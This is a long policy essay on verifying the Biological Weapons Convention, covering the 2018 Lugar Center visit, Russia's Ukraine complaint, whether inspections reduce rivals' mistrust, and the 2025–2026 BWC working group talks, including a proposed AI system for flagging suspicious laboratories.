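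These visits can help laboratories improve their procedures. Like the trial visits during the protocol talks, they are better evidence that a host can protect its secrets than that it is complying with the treaty, because the host chooses the site, the date and the rules. Most guests also have little reason to suspect the host. The governments that organise these reviews say the reviews are no substitute for verification.

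### The Lugar Center

The next review was a harder test because a rival had accused the host. The Lugar Center, a public health laboratory in Tbilisi, opened in 2013 with American support and is named after the US senator who promoted the programme behind it. Georgia owns it, but a US Army medical research unit rents space there. In 2013, a Russian official claimed that the laboratory had "a powerful offensive potential" and violated the BWC, according to Civil.ge's *Russia Speaks against Medical Research Center in Georgia*.

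In July 2018 Georgia invited every member of the BWC to visit the Lugar Center that November. In October the Russian general Igor Kirillov alleged that illegal experiments there had killed more than 73 people in 2015 and 2016. The head of Georgia's disease control agency called the allegations "unimaginable falsehoods and slander", according to Agenda.ge's *International experts explore the activities of Lugar Center*.

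The visiting team had three observers and 19 experts and diplomats from 17 countries, including the United States, Germany, Iraq and Kazakhstan. The hosts could restrict access under the rules for reasons such as national security or unpublished research, but the team reported seeing every part of the site, including the American unit's rooms. Four members with the right training spent three hours in the high-containment laboratory. The team questioned staff, examined records, and compared the centre's size, staffing and microbes with what Georgia had declared under the BWC. It could not use its own cameras, and its report mentions no sampling.

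The team observed "nothing that was inconsistent with prophylactic, protective and other peaceful purposes". *Building Confidence through Transparency* (Georgia and Germany, 2018) includes the team's full report, which does not mention the alleged deaths. A two-day tour with 16 weeks' notice could not have ruled out the deaths, but Russia had published no evidence that the visitors could check.

Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, one of the observers, reports in her independent account, *Transparency visit to the Lugar Center, Georgia* (2018), that the visitors left more confident that Georgia was complying, and she calls the visit "exemplary". But television crews had met the visitors as they got off the bus, and a Georgian minister had called the visit a "tool to counter false media propaganda". The team members largely agreed about what they had seen, yet they took nearly three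 hours to settle the wording of an 11-paragraph report because they knew governments would use it politically.

Lentzos also worries that formal interviews, written questions and requests for photographs made the visit look too much like an inspection. This concern is reasonable for an ordinary peer review, but a visit meant to answer an accusation probably needs more of all three, along with agreed rules on sampling and medical records.

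Russia did not take part. The American embassy said Russia had declined, according to Agenda.ge. Russian official Grigory Karasin later said Moscow had received no official invitation, while Georgia insisted that its 2018 offer had included Russia, as 1TV reports. Georgia's version is more convincing because the invitation went to all members of the treaty.

When Georgia later offered access again, the Russian foreign ministry said it would accept only if its experts could enter all the laboratories, including those under American control, and see every document they requested (Caucasus Watch, *Georgia to allow Russian experts access to Lugar Center, Russia protests again*). The 2018 team had seen all the laboratories and many documents, so Russia could have tested much of this access by joining that team.

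Russia and China were among the countries that commented on the visit at a meeting in Geneva that December. Participants disagreed about the purpose of such visits, and some warned that conclusions from them could be political without a sound method. The criticism was fair. The visit did reassure governments willing to attend, but it had no visible effect on Russia.

### Russia's complaint about Ukraine

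In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia made similar accusations about American-supported laboratories there. It first requested a consultative meeting under Article V of the BWC, held in September. The United States said that it and Ukraine had answered every allegation, while China said that some Russian questions remained unanswered. The meeting ended without agreement on whether the accusations had any merit, according to Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022).

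On 24 October Russia complained to the Security Council under Article VI. Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) describes Russia's draft resolution, which would have set up a commission to investigate and report by 30 November. All 15 Council members would have sat on the commission, including Russia and the United States. Russia supplied a 310-page document in support.

The Council voted on 2 November. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The resolution needed nine votes, so it would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed it.

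The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022) shows that many of those who abstained criticized Russia's case. Norway had studied Russia's documents and found mostly Russia's own assertions and interpretations. It also objected that Russia, as the accuser, had drafted the resolution setting up the investigation. Mexico said that Russia had not provided the evidence Article VI requires, and that a commission could not do the work in 28 days. Ireland and Albania also found no credible evidence.

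They had strong reasons to refuse, but as a result the Council sent no one to examine the laboratories, and Moscow could keep saying that its questions were unanswered. A standing body of inspectors might have given other governments an independent finding, though Russia's response to the Lugar visit suggests that it might not have accepted one. India and Brazil, which both abstained, called during the debate for new negotiations on a legally binding verification protocol.

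## Does verification make rival militaries less mistrustful?

Georgia's 2018 invitation reassured the governments that accepted it but not Russia, and the wider evidence is similarly mixed. Verification can reduce a government's suspicion that its rival is breaking a particular promise, but inspections seem to do much less to reduce broader mistrust. Inspectors and the people they meet often come to trust one another, though there is little evidence that their superiors do.

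### How anyone could tell

No published study appears to have measured officers' mistrust of a rival before and after inspections. The remaining evidence is indirect, and all of it has weaknesses.

Intelligence and compliance assessments record what a government's analysts believed at the time. If inspections lowered mistrust, later assessments should rate secret violations as less likely. But politics can shape these judgements. *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) describes how officials in Ronald Reagan's first term assumed that the Soviet Union was cheating even where they had no direct evidence, and saw apparent compliance as a disguise.

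Force planning is better evidence of how much a military trusts its rival, because mistakes are expensive. A general staff that expects less cheating can buy fewer weapons to guard against it. However, governments also cut military budgets when they run short of money, as the Soviet Union did in the late 1980s.

Surveys and interviews of officers would measure mistrust most directly, but serving officers can rarely speak freely about a rival, and retired ones may remember the past in light of what happened later. Public polls are easier to find, though the public's views may differ a good deal from those of officers. Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, written before the INF Treaty, cites a poll in which 65% of Americans did not trust the Soviet Union to keep its word.

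A state's willingness to accept further limits is also easy to observe. Washington and Moscow followed the INF Treaty with START I, but nothing replaced New START. But a state may accept a new limit to save money, or because it trusts the monitoring, without expecting its rival to be more honest.

### What clean inspections can teach

Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is cheating. It carries out five inspections, each with a 30% chance of catching a cheat, and finds nothing. A cheat would pass all five with a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%, while a state that kept its word would certainly pass. The government can revise its suspicion using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives:

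**suspicion afterwards = pm / (pm + 1 − p)**

If a state initially puts the probability that its rival is cheating at p = 0.5, and a cheat has a probability of m = 0.17 of passing every inspection, then its suspicion falls to about 14% once the rival has passed them all.

This large drop depends on inspectors having access to the places where cheating would happen. Suppose the government thinks inspectors can reach only a fifth of possible cheating. If the rival keeps moving its secret work, each visit has a new one-in-five chance of being in the right area, and the chance of detecting cheating falls to 6% a visit. Five clean inspections would then lower suspicion only to about 42%, although 50 would lower it to about 4%.

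Inspections reduce suspicion less if the other four-fifths of possible cheating would be in places that inspectors can never enter. Five clean inspections then leave suspicion at about 45%, and no number of further visits could bring it below 44%.

| Suspicion beforehand | After five clean inspections, all cheating within reach | A fifth within reach, changing with each visit | A fifth within reach, the rest permanently hidden |
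|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 8% | 8% |
| 50% | 14% | 42% | 45% |
| 90% | 60% | 87% | 88% |

A general staff that was initially 90% sure its rival was cheating would still think cheating more likely than not after five clean inspections, even if inspectors could go everywhere.

These figures also cover only whether the rival is cheating now. A rival that would cheat if it could may behave well because inspectors are watching, and its record would look much like an honest state's. Suppose a government sees a 50% chance that its rival is this kind of opportunist, and that inspections deter such a rival nine times out of ten. Five clean inspections would lower that estimate only to about 48%. Better deterrence makes an agreement safer, but it makes good behaviour less informative about the rival's intentions.

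Some officials would not lower their suspicion at all after a clean inspection, so their m in the formula is 1. Wheeler and colleagues quote Allan Krass, who wrote about verification in the 1980s. Krass thought verification would lead people who treated Soviet compliance as a trick only to "demands for even more verification and even greater distrust".

### Inspection as a costly signal

A state's decision to admit inspectors might reveal something about its intentions even before they find anything. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed the underlying argument about costly signals in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) and applied it to Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West. A costly signal is an action that would hurt a hostile state more than a well-meaning one. Opening a military base fits this description fairly well, because any host may lose secrets, but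 a host that is cheating also risks being caught.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give a numerical version of Kydd's model. In each of two rounds, both states choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, a benign state gets 2 and a hostile state gets 1. A state that takes advantage of a cooperative partner gets 1 if benign and 2 if hostile. A state that cooperates alone loses 1, and if neither cooperates, both get 0. The stakes in the first round are *a* times those in the second. Each state's trust, *t*, is the probability it assigns to the other being benign.

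Consider a hostile state that pretends to be benign in the first round. With these payoffs, pretending costs it a, and it expects to gain 2t by exploiting a trusting partner in the second round. It therefore pretends only if a is less than 2t. A benign state expects the same 2t from later cooperation, but its first step costs only a(1 − 2t). When t is below one half, first-round cooperation is a reliable signal if:

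**2t < a < 2t / (1 − 2t)**

If trust is one in three, the first step must have between 0.67 and 2 times the stakes of the second. If trust is one in ten, the range is only 0.20 to 0.25. Kydd argues that a suitable first step always exists, however low trust is. That is true in this example, but the range becomes so narrow that real governments could easily miss it. A tour of a showpiece laboratory would not prove much, because a state with something to hide could safely give one. Unlimited access to military headquarters would be so risky that even an honest state would refuse.

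Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. Each player knew whether they were benign or hostile, but knew only the odds that their partner was benign. Benign players made less than 60% of the cooperative first moves when the stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when they were highest. As Kydd predicted, pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were in between.

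But when initial trust was low, 60–80% of these pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. In Kydd's theory, initial distrust should not prevent reassurance if the first step is well chosen, but in the laboratory it often did. The behaviour of students playing for a dollar is weak evidence of how generals would behave, and the game did not involve inspections. However, Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation, so real rivals may cooperate less.

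Costly signals may also persuade mainly people who were already not very worried. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 Iran nuclear deal. Those who needed reassurance least were the most likely to change their beliefs, so the signals polarized opinion further. If military officers react the same way, an inspection agreement could fail to reassure the most suspicious of them.

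### Two cases in which trust grew

Some of the best first-hand evidence that verification can build trust comes from nuclear weapons scientists. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited the size of underground nuclear tests, but the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how to measure the explosions, which held up ratification. In 1988 they tried to settle the disagreement with a joint experiment. On 17 August the Americans exploded a nuclear device in Nevada, and both sides measured the explosion on site. The two sides repeated the experiment in September at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk.

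American participants were often surprised at how well the two teams worked together, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. The Soviets had even invited the Americans to drill a hole at Semipalatinsk with their own rig.

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* includes recollections from two Soviet participants. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to talk to American physicists, not the new monitoring methods. Evgeny Avrorin recalled that both sides "developed a level of trust in each other". He also remembered an American at Semipalatinsk who, after getting to know Soviet people, could no longer imagine the two countries starting a war.

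Troy Wade, who took part in the negotiations on the American side, described more friction in an oral history (UNLV, *Interview with Troy Wade*, 2004). The Soviet visitors caused tension among workers at the Nevada site, and both delegations included intelligence agents. But Wade also thought the relationships they formed were important after the Soviet Union collapsed.

The scientists' work had a practical result, since the two countries ratified the treaty in 1990. But it is harder to show that the experiment improved trust more widely. The James Martin Center calls the experiment a product of the thaw that followed Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. And the participants were weapons scientists, who had far more in common with their counterparts than most officers do.

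The evidence from Argentina and Brazil covers a much longer period. In the 1970s both countries had military governments and were developing nuclear technology that could have led to weapons. Since 1991 they have inspected each other's nuclear material through a joint agency, ABACC, which works alongside the IAEA. Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* credits the agency with creating the mutual trust the two countries needed to establish themselves as states without nuclear weapons.

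Nuclear Engineering International adds that inspectors have a natural reason to be thorough when checking a neighboring country. It also links the inspections to a better political climate and a tenfold increase in economic cooperation. The inspections probably contributed little to that increase, because the two governments were also integrating their economies through a new trade bloc, Mercosur.

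Relations between Argentina and Brazil had been improving for more than a decade before the inspections began. The two countries settled a dispute over hydroelectric dams in 1979, and their military presidents signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, which led to informal meetings of technical experts. Research published by LSE shows that cooperation and transparency were growing before either country returned to civilian rule. In early 1984 Brazil informally proposed that both sides renounce nuclear tests, and Argentina soon suggested mutual inspections (Americas Quarterly, 2015).

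Better relations between Argentina and Brazil had not removed all the mistrust. After 1985 both countries kept open the option of developing nuclear explosives for supposedly peaceful purposes, and international safeguards still did not cover sensitive parts of their programmes, according to the Wilson Center's *Resolving the Dilemma of Nuclear Mistrust*. Experts from the two countries met regularly and designed the inspection system. Nuclear Engineering International argues that these meetings helped turn rivalry into cooperation.

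This is probably the strongest case for the view that verification reduces mistrust. Better political relations made inspections possible, and the inspections then addressed a doubt they had left unresolved. The case is also unusual because soldiers ran both governments when the cooperation began, so the armed forces helped start the policy.

### Open Skies and the missile inspections

The Open Skies Treaty was meant to build trust between much larger military rivals. Its members signed it in 1992, and from 2002 it allowed 34 states in Europe and North America to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The host received 72 hours' notice, and its military personnel could travel with the visiting crew. The treaty did not limit weapons, so the flights were mainly a confidence-building measure. SIPRI describes their purpose as increasing transparency, building trust and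 reducing military tension.

Members of the Treaty on Open Skies carried out more than 1,500 flights, according to The Organization for World Peace's *Russia to Leave Treaty on Open Skies*. Graef (2020) argues that regular contact between NATO and Russian officers helped to build trust. This is plausible, but any trust between the officers did not stop their governments from quarrelling over the flights.

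One quarrel began in 2014 with a Polish flight over Kaliningrad, a small Russian territory on the Baltic Sea. The aircraft reportedly flew back and forth for an unusually long distance. Russia then limited flights there to 500 km, citing the safety of civilian aircraft. The Wilson Quarterly (2021) reports that the United States responded by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii and the Aleutian Islands.

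The photographs also gave both sides material for their political arguments. Egel and Vaynman call the information from Open Skies critical to the American response to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014. Open Nuclear Network's *An Open Question* describes how Russian officials presented images from one flight as evidence of their own openness. Egel and Vaynman note that governments can show such pictures to allies or rivals without revealing their intelligence sources. This advantage also makes the pictures as useful for accusing a rival as for reassuring one.

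The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, mainly citing Russian violations, and Russia gave formal notice of its own withdrawal the following June. Sokov's *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* attributes Russia's decision partly to concern that NATO allies would still give the United States data on Russia. After almost 20 years of flights, each government still suspected the other of abusing the treaty. RUSI's *The Open Skies Treaty and Prospects for European Confidence-Building Measures* observes that any large military activity in Europe immediately aroused suspicion.

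The Carnegie Endowment (2021) describes the treaty as a victim of a wider conflict between Russia and the West. If that is right, the treaty's collapse shows that the flights could not withstand a serious decline in relations, but they may still have had an effect before then.

New START inspections ran smoothly during much of the same decline. American inspectors continued to confirm Russia's warhead figures until March 2020, six years after Washington had publicly accused Moscow of violating the INF Treaty with a different missile. Confidence in the New START figures evidently did not make American officials trust Russia in general. Relations might have deteriorated faster without the inspections, but there is no way to know.

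### Does trust have to come first?

Rivals often accept inspections when relations are already improving, so it is hard to tell whether the inspections themselves reduce mistrust. Wheeler and colleagues argue that intrusive verification requires some trust beforehand, because inspections make a state vulnerable and its leaders must expect the other side not to take advantage.

Their main evidence is the order of events before the INF Treaty. Gorbachev first met Reagan in Geneva in November 1985, where each promised not to seek military superiority. The next year Gorbachev told his negotiator at a security conference in Stockholm to accept on-site inspections, despite opposition from the General Staff, the defence ministry and the KGB. After they met again in Reykjavik that October, Gorbachev told the veteran Soviet ambassador to Washington that he could work with Reagan. In June 1987 he agreed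 to inspections of missile factories and storage sites.

Reagan offered few equivalent concessions, but his administration did not exploit Gorbachev's concessions or boast about them. Wheeler and colleagues think this restraint was enough to strengthen Gorbachev's trust. Greiner, in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, also argues that the treaty would have been impossible if the two leaders had not come to trust each other.

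Other scholars think the Soviet economy was so weak that any leader would have had to make concessions. Wheeler and colleagues reply that Gorbachev's closest competitors for the leadership in 1985 would probably have chosen confrontation. This is a good argument that Gorbachev mattered, but it does not show that his trust in Reagan mattered.

His own accounts are also inconsistent. In his memoirs he called an April 1987 meeting with Secretary of State George Shultz a "milestone". At the time, he complained to the Politburo that Shultz had brought nothing new and was too close to the "military-industrial complex". Two months later he accepted the inspections anyway. Memoirs may therefore exaggerate how much trust existed when the decisions were made.

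*The Practices of Strategic Arms Control Negotiations* (Alecsandru, 2020) examined three other American negotiations with Moscow and found mixed results. New START fits the argument best. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev held secret exchanges on missile defence and Iran, and Alecsandru concludes that the trust they built shaped the treaty's verification terms. In the SALT II talks of the late 1970s, the chief negotiators mattered more than Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev did.

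The third case, the Moscow Treaty of 2002, had no verification provisions of its own. Alecsandru finds that George W. Bush trusted Vladimir Putin a little, but that Putin did not trust him. This fits the view that intrusive verification needs mutual trust, but the case is a weak test because the two countries could still rely on START I's inspections.

Egel and Vaynman disagree that trust must come first. They argue that a state only has to believe that its rival sees some benefit in cooperating, and that rivals have reached agreements when relations were bad as well as when they were good. They count the INF Treaty as an agreement from a tense period, while Wheeler and colleagues present it as the result of growing trust. Both descriptions are reasonable, because relations in 1987 were still tense but had improved much since Soviet negotiators walked out of the arms talks earlier in the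 decade.

Vaynman's argument that uncertainty about a rival can make agreement more likely helps to reconcile these accounts. A government that once put the chance of its rival cheating at 90% and now puts it at 50% is less mistrustful, although it still does not trust its rival. Inspections can also change its view more when it starts from 50%. In the earlier table, when all cheating is within inspectors' reach, five clean inspections lower suspicion by 36 percentage points from a starting level of 50%, compared with 30 points from 90% and eight points from 10%.

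Better relations may therefore allow inspections to begin, and the inspections may then reduce mistrust further. Argentina and Brazil fit this pattern well. To test it properly, researchers would have to compare pairs of rivals whose relations were improving at a similar rate, where only some pairs admitted inspectors. They would also need records of what officers in each country believed. Vaynman's collection of agreements could help identify suitable cases, but not measure those beliefs.

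### Inspectors, general staffs and leaders

Inspectors have the most direct contact with the other side, so their opinions seem the most likely to change, though not always for the better. The scientists at Semipalatinsk worked with hosts who helped them do their job, but the visits to Soviet and Russian biological institutes left Western governments less inclined to believe the hosts.

A general staff usually sees only the inspectors' reports, and its job is to prepare for what a rival could do. During the arguments over Stockholm, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet General Staff, repeatedly accused the diplomat who favoured inspections of "state treason". Working in groups may make such views harder to change. In a large experiment described by Kertzer, groups initially judged an adversary more resolute than individuals did, and then changed their assessments less when given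 new information. The experiment measured beliefs about resolve, not honesty, so it supports this only indirectly.

Leaders can change their minds more quickly, but they may trust only a particular counterpart. In 1987 Gorbachev worried that Reagan, weakened by the Iran–Contra scandal and with less than two years left in office, might be unable to keep his promises. Brad Roberts, a senior Pentagon official during the New START talks, told Alecsandru that trust between Obama and Medvedev was enough to conclude the treaty but "didn't permeate other layers of decision-making". That personal trust may have helped the two governments agree on inspections, but the inspections continued without it for almost eight years after Medvedev left the presidency in 2012.

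## What could be verified in biological research today?

The parties to the BWC are discussing verification for the first time since the protocol failed in 2001, but have not begun to negotiate inspections. On verification, the current talks could at most produce a decision to set up another group to work out what to check and how.

### The working group since 2022

A review conference of the treaty's parties created the present working group in 2022. It assigned the group seven subjects, including verification, scientific advances and international cooperation, and gave it 60 days of meetings over four years. The group works by consensus, so any government can block its report.

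The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), submitted by its Brazilian chairman, makes limited proposals. It recommends a second group to develop "concrete compliance and verification measures". That group would consider mandatory declarations, on-site checks and investigations of suspected violations, and would report to the review conference due in 2032. The treaty's permanent staff would grow from four people to seven.

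The 2022 conference had hoped for a result by the end of 2025. When the December 2025 session closed, delegates had reached page 21 of a 29-page draft and agreed on about half of it. They spent almost all of the last day on a scheme for international cooperation. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), by the independent observer Richard Guthrie, describes delegates repeatedly returning to old arguments. Guthrie singles out Iran for proposing changes that no other delegation had supported.

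Russia had also stopped a plan a year earlier to adopt part of the package at a special conference. CBW Events (2025) describes Russia's objections as procedural, while Iran's were about substance. The parties' annual meeting in December 2025 lasted only a day because Russia again disputed how observers could take part, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025).

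The 2026 sessions went better. By February, delegates generally agreed that a verification group should exist, and by the end of August they had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the text. But all of this agreement is provisional, and the remaining text includes some of the hardest questions. The Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference warned that without a deal in December "the whole process risks imploding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

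The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, with five working days to finish. UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded delegates in a video message that the treaty provides no way to verify compliance, according to *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Any report the group adopts will go to a review conference in 2027.

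### What the governments want

In February the United States proposed that the new group should consider only Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Many delegations objected, as CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes. Some wanted verification to cover Article X's promises of peaceful cooperation, while others pointed out that other articles also contain prohibitions. The American position is reasonable on Article X, since inspectors looking for weapons could hardly judge whether a country had shared enough technology. It is weaker on Article III, which forbids helping anyone else acquire biological weapons.

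In August the Americans also questioned the phrase "legally-binding". Other delegations have long argued that no effective verification system is voluntary. American officials think the main problem is cheating by others. At the launch of a report on deterring biological attacks, the defence official Robert Kadlec said that the United States fully complied with its treaty obligations but its adversaries lacked good faith, according to DVIDS's *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*.

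In September 2026, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called for a BWC mechanism to assess scientific advances and check related research, according to *俄外長：一系列國家的軍事生物活動引發嚴重質疑* (2026), from Sputnik's Chinese service. He also accused several unnamed states of suspicious military biology abroad. In Geneva, Russia has proposed that states declare their military laboratories in other countries, which would affect the United States most. The proposal is reasonable in itself, but Russia passed up the chance to see such a laboratory in Georgia in 2018.

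China has called for a binding verification protocol for many years. In the current talks it has also sought recognition for the Tianjin guidelines, a voluntary code of conduct for scientists. An earlier draft would have "endorsed" them. In August the United States proposed deleting the reference, and China said that "acknowledge" was the weakest word it could accept. Since the two governments cannot agree on how to mention a voluntary code, they are probably not close to agreeing on inspections.

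Export controls are a major obstacle, as they were in the 1990s. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes them as deeply contested.

A Dutch diplomat proposed the most useful compromise of the August session. Under it, the new verification group would discuss prohibited activities, then agents and toxins, including their quantities, and finally equipment and means of delivery. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chairman asked whether everyone could accept the wording, and nobody objected. The wording is hard to oppose because it follows the structure of Article I of the treaty, but it leaves open how anyone would establish a microbe's intended purpose. Guthrie notes that diplomats rarely mention this test of purpose directly, although the whole treaty depends on it.

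### The American AI proposal

On 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would take the lead in enforcing the BWC and would develop "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". According to The Trench, this part of the speech took less than two minutes and came with no fact sheet or briefing paper.

American officials gave more details at a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December. The United States' flyer for the event, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the discussion questions. Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, suggested that AI could help governments complete their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, trace the source of an attack and screen DNA orders. He said it might "possibly support eventual verification measures" but did not describe any. The officials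 sidestepped questions about how anyone would prepare such a system or make sure it worked.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called the announcement a "meaningful opportunity" for people who want a stronger treaty. This was fair, since the United States had resisted verification for more than 20 years. But Guthrie's daily reports on the February and August 2026 sessions record no American plan for the system, so The Trench's scepticism looks better founded so far.

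Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* describes a system that could compare a state's annual declarations with its budgets, laws, purchases, patents, trade data and scientific publications, in many languages. Satellite images could help inspectors plan a visit. The system might flag a laboratory that suddenly changes what it buys or stops publishing, and a human analyst would then review the flag.

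This would be useful work that four staff members could not do by hand. But although the system could detect that a laboratory had stopped publishing, it could not determine whether the research had become secret, the laboratory had lost a grant or its best scientist had moved away.

The available data are also uneven. In 2025, 113 states submitted declarations, but 74 restricted access, so the public can read only 39. Georgetown Security Studies Review warns that a system using public data would therefore scrutinize open countries most closely and could miss much of what happens in closed ones. Treaty members can read one another's restricted declarations, so a system they ran jointly could do better if they agreed to let it use those declarations.

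The states would also have to agree on who ran the system. Russia and China would be unlikely to accept findings from an American system whose workings they could not examine. If they could examine it, a government with something to hide could learn what the system searched for and arrange its purchases and publications to avoid detection. It could also plant false information in public sources.

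### Two hundred false alarms

Even a very accurate system would flag more innocent laboratories than violators, because violations are rare. In a hypothetical example, a system examines 10,000 laboratories, five of which are breaking the treaty. If it catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 2% of the others, it will flag about 200 innocent laboratories and four or five violators.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
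|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories in violation | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Other laboratories | about 200 | about 9,795 | 9,995 |

On average, the system would catch four or five violators and produce about 200 false alarms. The probability that a flagged laboratory is in violation is:

**4.5 / (4.5 + 200) ≈ 2.2%**

A flag would still help inspectors decide where to look. It would raise the probability of a violation from 0.05% to 2.2% and leave about 200 places to consider instead of 10,000. But an accusation based only on a flag would be wrong about 44 times out of 45. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.05% before true alarms outnumbered false ones.

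A second check would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's. With the same error rates, it would leave about four violators and four innocent laboratories flagged. But another AI system that read the same publications and purchase records would probably make many of the same mistakes. A visit or a sample is more likely to provide independent evidence.

A suspicious government might interpret the same flag differently. If its intelligence agency already thought there was a 50% chance that a particular laboratory in a rival state was making weapons, a flag with these error rates would raise that estimate to 98%. A neutral government that started from 0.05% would still think the laboratory was almost certainly innocent. The system could therefore widen their disagreement even if both governments trusted it completely.

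Nobody could be sure of the system's error rates either. Engineers would need many known violations to measure how often it caught them, and well-documented cases are rare. The best-known cases, the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes, operated before most laboratory work left digital records.

The parties would therefore have to agree in advance on what happens after a flag. Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests notifying the state concerned, explaining the reasons for the flag and allowing time for a written reply. If questions remained, the parties would move to consultations under Article V. This would give an innocent laboratory a fair chance to explain itself, but Article V gives no one the right to visit, so a state could send an unconvincing reply and do nothing more.

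The procedure would be more useful if it also settled who sees a flag first, what evidence justifies a visit and who can close a case. Without such rules, a government could publicize whichever of the 200 false alarms embarrassed its rival, and a real violator could point out that nearly all flags were wrong.

Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a voluntary one-year trial using declarations and public information. The trial's success would depend on how complete the declarations became and how many questions governments resolved. These are sensible measures of transparency, but they would not show whether the system could find a violator.

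### What could follow a flag

Visits are still the most direct way to find out what a laboratory does. Under managed access, the host could cover computer screens and the labels on commercial strains while inspectors checked whether the equipment, staff and animals fitted the declared work. A vaccine laboratory with far more production capacity than it needed would have to explain the excess, but the excess would be indirect evidence of purpose. At several Russian sites in the 1990s, visitors found such excess capacity and still could not rule out peaceful uses.

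The working group's draft encourages governments to hold practice inspections with industry. Earlier trials mostly showed that a cooperative host could protect its secrets. In a better test, the host would simulate a forbidden project to see whether the inspectors noticed it.

Environmental sampling could reveal organisms that a host did not mention. Inspectors would wipe benches, drains and air filters, then sequence any DNA they collected and compare it with that of known organisms. Traces may survive cleaning, and sequencing can sometimes reveal deliberate genetic changes. However, a positive result does not show how much of an organism the laboratory grew or why.

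The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 illustrate this problem. Investigators used rare genetic variants to link the spores to a flask at an army laboratory in Maryland. Scientists there used the flask's contents to test vaccines, which was a legitimate purpose even if someone later misused the spores. In 2011 the US National Research Council reviewed the scientific evidence and concluded that it could not by itself definitively establish where the spores in the letters came from, even though the investigators had worked in their own country with full legal powers.

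Sampling provides much stronger evidence when an organism should not be present at all. Under arrangements overseen by the World Health Organization (WHO), only two laboratories may keep live smallpox virus, one in the United States and one in Russia. Confirmed live virus anywhere else would be very hard to explain as legitimate.

Hosts would worry that sequencing could reveal valuable commercial strains. Inspectors could reduce this risk by using equipment that reports only matches to an agreed list, much as chemical weapons inspectors do. But this equipment would miss any organism not on the list, including newly designed ones.

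Outbreak investigators start with evidence from outside the laboratory. They compare when and where people fell ill, sequence samples from patients and animals, and look for a common source. At Sverdlovsk, such an investigation eventually pointed to a military compound. This method can show that a microbe escaped, but not why the laboratory had it.

It also depends on early access. In June 2025 a WHO expert group reported that the available evidence favoured a natural spread of COVID-19 from animals, but that a laboratory accident could not be ruled out. China had not provided the genetic sequences from early patients that the group had requested, or enough information about market animals and laboratories in Wuhan. Without this data the group could not resolve the suspicion, though refusing to share it does not prove guilt.

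The UN Secretary-General's power to investigate alleged biological attacks may also change. In October 2026 Russia and 17 other countries asked for a review of the procedure (Sputnik, *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism*, 2026), including China and Iran (闫, *中俄等18国发表联合声明*, 2026). The guidelines date from 1990, and only some technical appendices have changed since, in 2007. China has nominated experts and laboratories, and led laboratory tests for the mechanism in 2022 and 2024. An update makes sense because sequencing has improved so much, but reopening the rules would also give governments a chance to weaken them.

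Records of DNA orders are another kind of evidence, because many biological projects begin with an order for custom DNA. Some suppliers check both the customer and the requested sequence, and members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium do this voluntarily under a common protocol. Georgetown Security Studies Review points out that lists of dangerous organisms are unsuited to recognising new sequences, and suggests that AI models could estimate what an unfamiliar sequence does.

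An order record can show who bought a DNA sequence, when, and what reason the buyer gave. Investigators could compare that reason with the laboratory's declaration, as UN inspectors compared Iraq's purchases of growth medium with its hospitals' needs. But a vaccine developer may order the same sequence as a weapons developer. The records are also more useful against individuals and small groups than against a large state, which can make its own DNA or order from a company it controls.

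### Limits on dangerous research

A treaty could try to avoid the question of purpose by banning certain kinds of research outright. The two most discussed candidates are work that makes pathogens more dangerous and the creation of mirror life. Many molecules in living things have a left-handed or right-handed form, and mirror organisms would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They called on researchers not to create such bacteria, and thought the ability to do so was at least ten years away.

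No treaty between rival states specifically bans either kind of research. The BWC would forbid either if a state did it for hostile purposes, but it sets no limit that applies regardless of purpose.

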